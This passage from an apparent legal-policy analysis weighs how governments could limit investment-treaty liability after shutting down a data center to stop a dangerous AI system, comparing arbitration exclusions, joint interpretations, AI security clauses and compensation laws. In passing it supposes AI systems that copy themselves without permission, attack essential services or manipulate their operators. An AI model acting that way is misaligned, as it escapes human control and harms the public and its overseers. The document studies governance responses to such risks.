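Not many officials would probably weigh the risk of treaty claims while a system spreads, and an investor would have no time to send a threatening letter. Treaty risk is more likely to matter beforehand, when lawyers review a proposed shutdown law or write the emergency plan. The political scientists Berge and Berger, whom Iberrakene and colleagues cite, think this deterrent effect is stronger in states whose ministries coordinate well, because legal warnings reach the people who draft the rules. A well-coordinated government could therefore add more delay to its emergency plan than a disorganized one, for example by requiring a treaty lawyer's approval before anyone cuts the power.

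The Nexperia case suggests that a government can act quickly despite a treaty. The Dutch minister used powers that no government had used since the law granting them was adopted in 1952, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. He did so as a precaution, to keep Nexperia's chips available in a future emergency, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He apparently suspended the order because of assurances that China would lift export restrictions that had disrupted Nexperia's production in Europe, rather than because of the owner's treaty claim, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*. A government that closes a data center might similarly worry more about an immediate response from the owner's home state than about an arbitration award years later.

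A claim has more time to influence how long a shutdown lasts. Panama closed its largest copper mine in 2023 after mass protests and a Supreme Court ruling. TriplePundit's *Panama's Copper Crisis* reports that the Canadian owner brought a $20 billion claim, then paused it when the government became willing to renegotiate. The article describes this as coercion, but the government had a strong reason to negotiate even without the claim, because the mine had produced about 5% of Panama's economic output. In state B, the same pressure might have led the government to restore power by day 50, when it was safe to do so, or as early as day 30, when it was still unsafe.

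### Excluding AI shutdowns from arbitration

Governments could change the rules before an emergency. The options can be compared against a case in which state B's treaty has no security clause, the whole shutdown broke the treaty, and the customary necessity defense failed because a lawful but very costly alternative existed. State B would then owe the full $431.5 million.

The strongest protection would be an exclusion like Article 29.5 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 2016 trade agreement. It lets a country deny investors arbitration over tobacco-control measures (Hirono, Gleeson and Freeman, 2016, *To what extent does a tobacco carve-out protect public health*). The United States left the agreement in 2017, but the other eleven countries kept this provision in its successor. The Public Health Communication Centre calls the exclusion partial and optional because it leaves other dispute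 routes open and a country has to choose to use it.

If the treaty had a similar exclusion for AI shutdowns, the operator could not bring its claim to arbitration. It would have to go to state B's courts or persuade state A to take up the dispute. Investors would lose their protection even for the 75 days after the danger had passed, and even if state B had invented the emergency.

An AI exclusion would also be much harder to define than one for cigarettes, because nearly every large data center runs some AI. A government could therefore close one over a tax dispute and call it an AI measure. The two states could reduce this risk by having a joint committee decide whether a shutdown qualifies, though the committee might deadlock.

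### Agreeing on what the treaty means

The two governments could instead issue a joint interpretation to tell tribunals how to read the existing text. The members of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did this in 2001, when the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* tied fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law.

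Canada and the European Union adopted a more detailed interpretation of their trade agreement, CETA, on March 5, 2026 (Global Affairs Canada, 2026). According to Mondaq's *CETA's Investment Regime Picks Up Steam*, a measure is manifestly arbitrary only if it has no rational connection to a legitimate aim. Indirect expropriation requires a radical loss of the investment's use, and a public-welfare measure qualifies only if its impact is clearly excessive. The 2024 draft published by Global Affairs Canada also reaffirmed the agreement's self-judging security clause. IISD's *CETA Joint Committee Adopts Binding Interpretation to Protect Climate and Environmental Measures* praises this method for updating a treaty without the political difficulty of renegotiating it. But the interpretation will bind tribunals only once the investment chapter takes effect, and Mondaq counted ten EU countries that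 had yet to ratify CETA.

An interpretation like CETA's would probably defeat the operator's claim for the hardware and the first 45 days, because cutting the power was rationally connected to stopping the system. The operator might still recover the $82.2 million for the later period if officials had no reason to keep the site shut. Investors could still go to arbitration but would lose most claims about measures that merely went further than necessary.

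State B should get the interpretation before the shutdown, because afterward state A would have an angry company to satisfy and less reason to agree. An interpretation issued during a case can also annoy arbitrators. The NAFTA notes appeared while a tribunal was hearing Pope & Talbot v. Canada, and italaw's *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. The Government of Canada* (2001) records that the tribunal wrote to the parties about their implications within two weeks. The tribunal later doubted that the notes were an interpretation rather than an amendment, but it held Canada liable even under the notes' narrower standard.

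Larger groups of states could also agree on an interpretation. The OECD's *Modernising Investment Treaties* (2026) summarizes talks in March about a possible joint interpretation of indirect expropriation.

### A clause naming AI emergencies

States could add a security clause written for AI to their investment treaties. It could list the dangers it covers, such as a system copying itself without permission or attacking essential services, and count a safer method as an alternative only if officials could have identified and used it in time. This would settle in advance much of what state B and the operator would otherwise argue about for years.

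If the clause covered only necessary measures, state B would owe $82.2 million. The two states could reduce the operator's loss by requiring payment for destroyed hardware. State B would then owe $382.2 million, and its officials would have a reason to try unplugging the network before destroying hardware. Self-judging wording would protect officials more but would make a pretext harder to expose.

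A detailed clause could become outdated quickly. A list focused on systems that copy themselves might miss one that manipulates its operators into doing its work. The drafters could add general words such as "or a similar danger", but more general wording would give the parties more to argue about.

### A shutdown law that pays

State B could also act alone by passing a shutdown law with quick court review and a fixed formula for compensation. Suppose the law requires State B to pay for ruined hardware in full and for half of lost income, and requires a judge to review the closure every fourteen days. The danger ended by day 45, so the judge might order the power back on at the day 56 review if engineers had finished their checks. The operator's total loss would fall from $431.5 million to about $361 million. State B would pay about $331 million of that, and the operator would bear the remaining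 $31 million or so.

Germany's compensation law failed in the Constitutional Court, and its formula would have left the companies waiting years for exact figures. A shutdown law should instead let an operator calculate most of its payment within days, and should reduce the payment if the operator ignored warnings.

The law wouldn't remove the treaty claim. But a tribunal would subtract what the operator had already received, and state B could require the operator to give up other claims in exchange for quick payment, as in the German settlement. Domestic owners would get the same money. An operator that expects to be paid also has less reason to hide a spreading system from the government, and that openness may be worth more to state B than the money any treaty defense would save.

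The disadvantage is that a definite bill of $331 million might deter a minister more than an uncertain claim years later. A national emergency fund could help by keeping the cost out of the ministry's budget.

| Change made before the shutdown | What state B would probably owe | What it would cost investors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $431.5 million | Nothing |
| Exclusion from arbitration | Nothing through arbitration | All treaty arbitration over AI shutdowns, even pretextual ones |
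| Joint interpretation like CETA's | Up to $82.2 million | Most claims about excessive but rational measures |
| AI clause covering necessary measures | $82.2 million | Compensation for the emergency period |
| The same clause, with payment for hardware | $382.2 million | Income lost during the emergency |
| Domestic law with the formula above | About $331 million, paid early | Half of lost income, if they give up their treaty claims |

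A state that can pursue only one of these measures should probably choose the domestic law. It needs no other government's consent, and it would shorten the shutdown as well as divide the cost. A joint interpretation would be a good addition where the other treaty party is willing.

### Why ending the treaty wouldn't help soon

A government that leaves its investment treaties can usually still face claims over existing investments, because most treaties contain a survival clause (also called a sunset clause) that protects those investments after the treaty ends, often for ten to twenty years. The European Union's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect on June 28, 2025, according to Mondaq's *What Options Remain For Investor-State Arbitration Under The ECT*, but that treaty's clause lasts twenty years, so investments made before the withdrawal could remain protected until 2045.

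Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the treaty's survival clause still allowed the British oil company Rockhopper to bring a claim in 2017 over a ban on drilling near the coast. Rockhopper won €190 million in 2022, although a committee annulled the award in 2025. Two states can usually agree to cancel a survival clause when they end their treaty, and EU members have tried to do this among themselves for the Energy Charter Treaty. A state that withdraws on its own can't cancel the clause.

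If state B left its treaty with state A tomorrow, a twenty-year survival clause would outlast the existing data center's fifteen-year life. The servers might lose protection much sooner, because survival clauses normally cover only investments made before the treaty ended, and an operator that replaces its servers every five years would soon own almost none from that time. The operator would argue that the new servers were part of the original investment, while state B would call them a new one.
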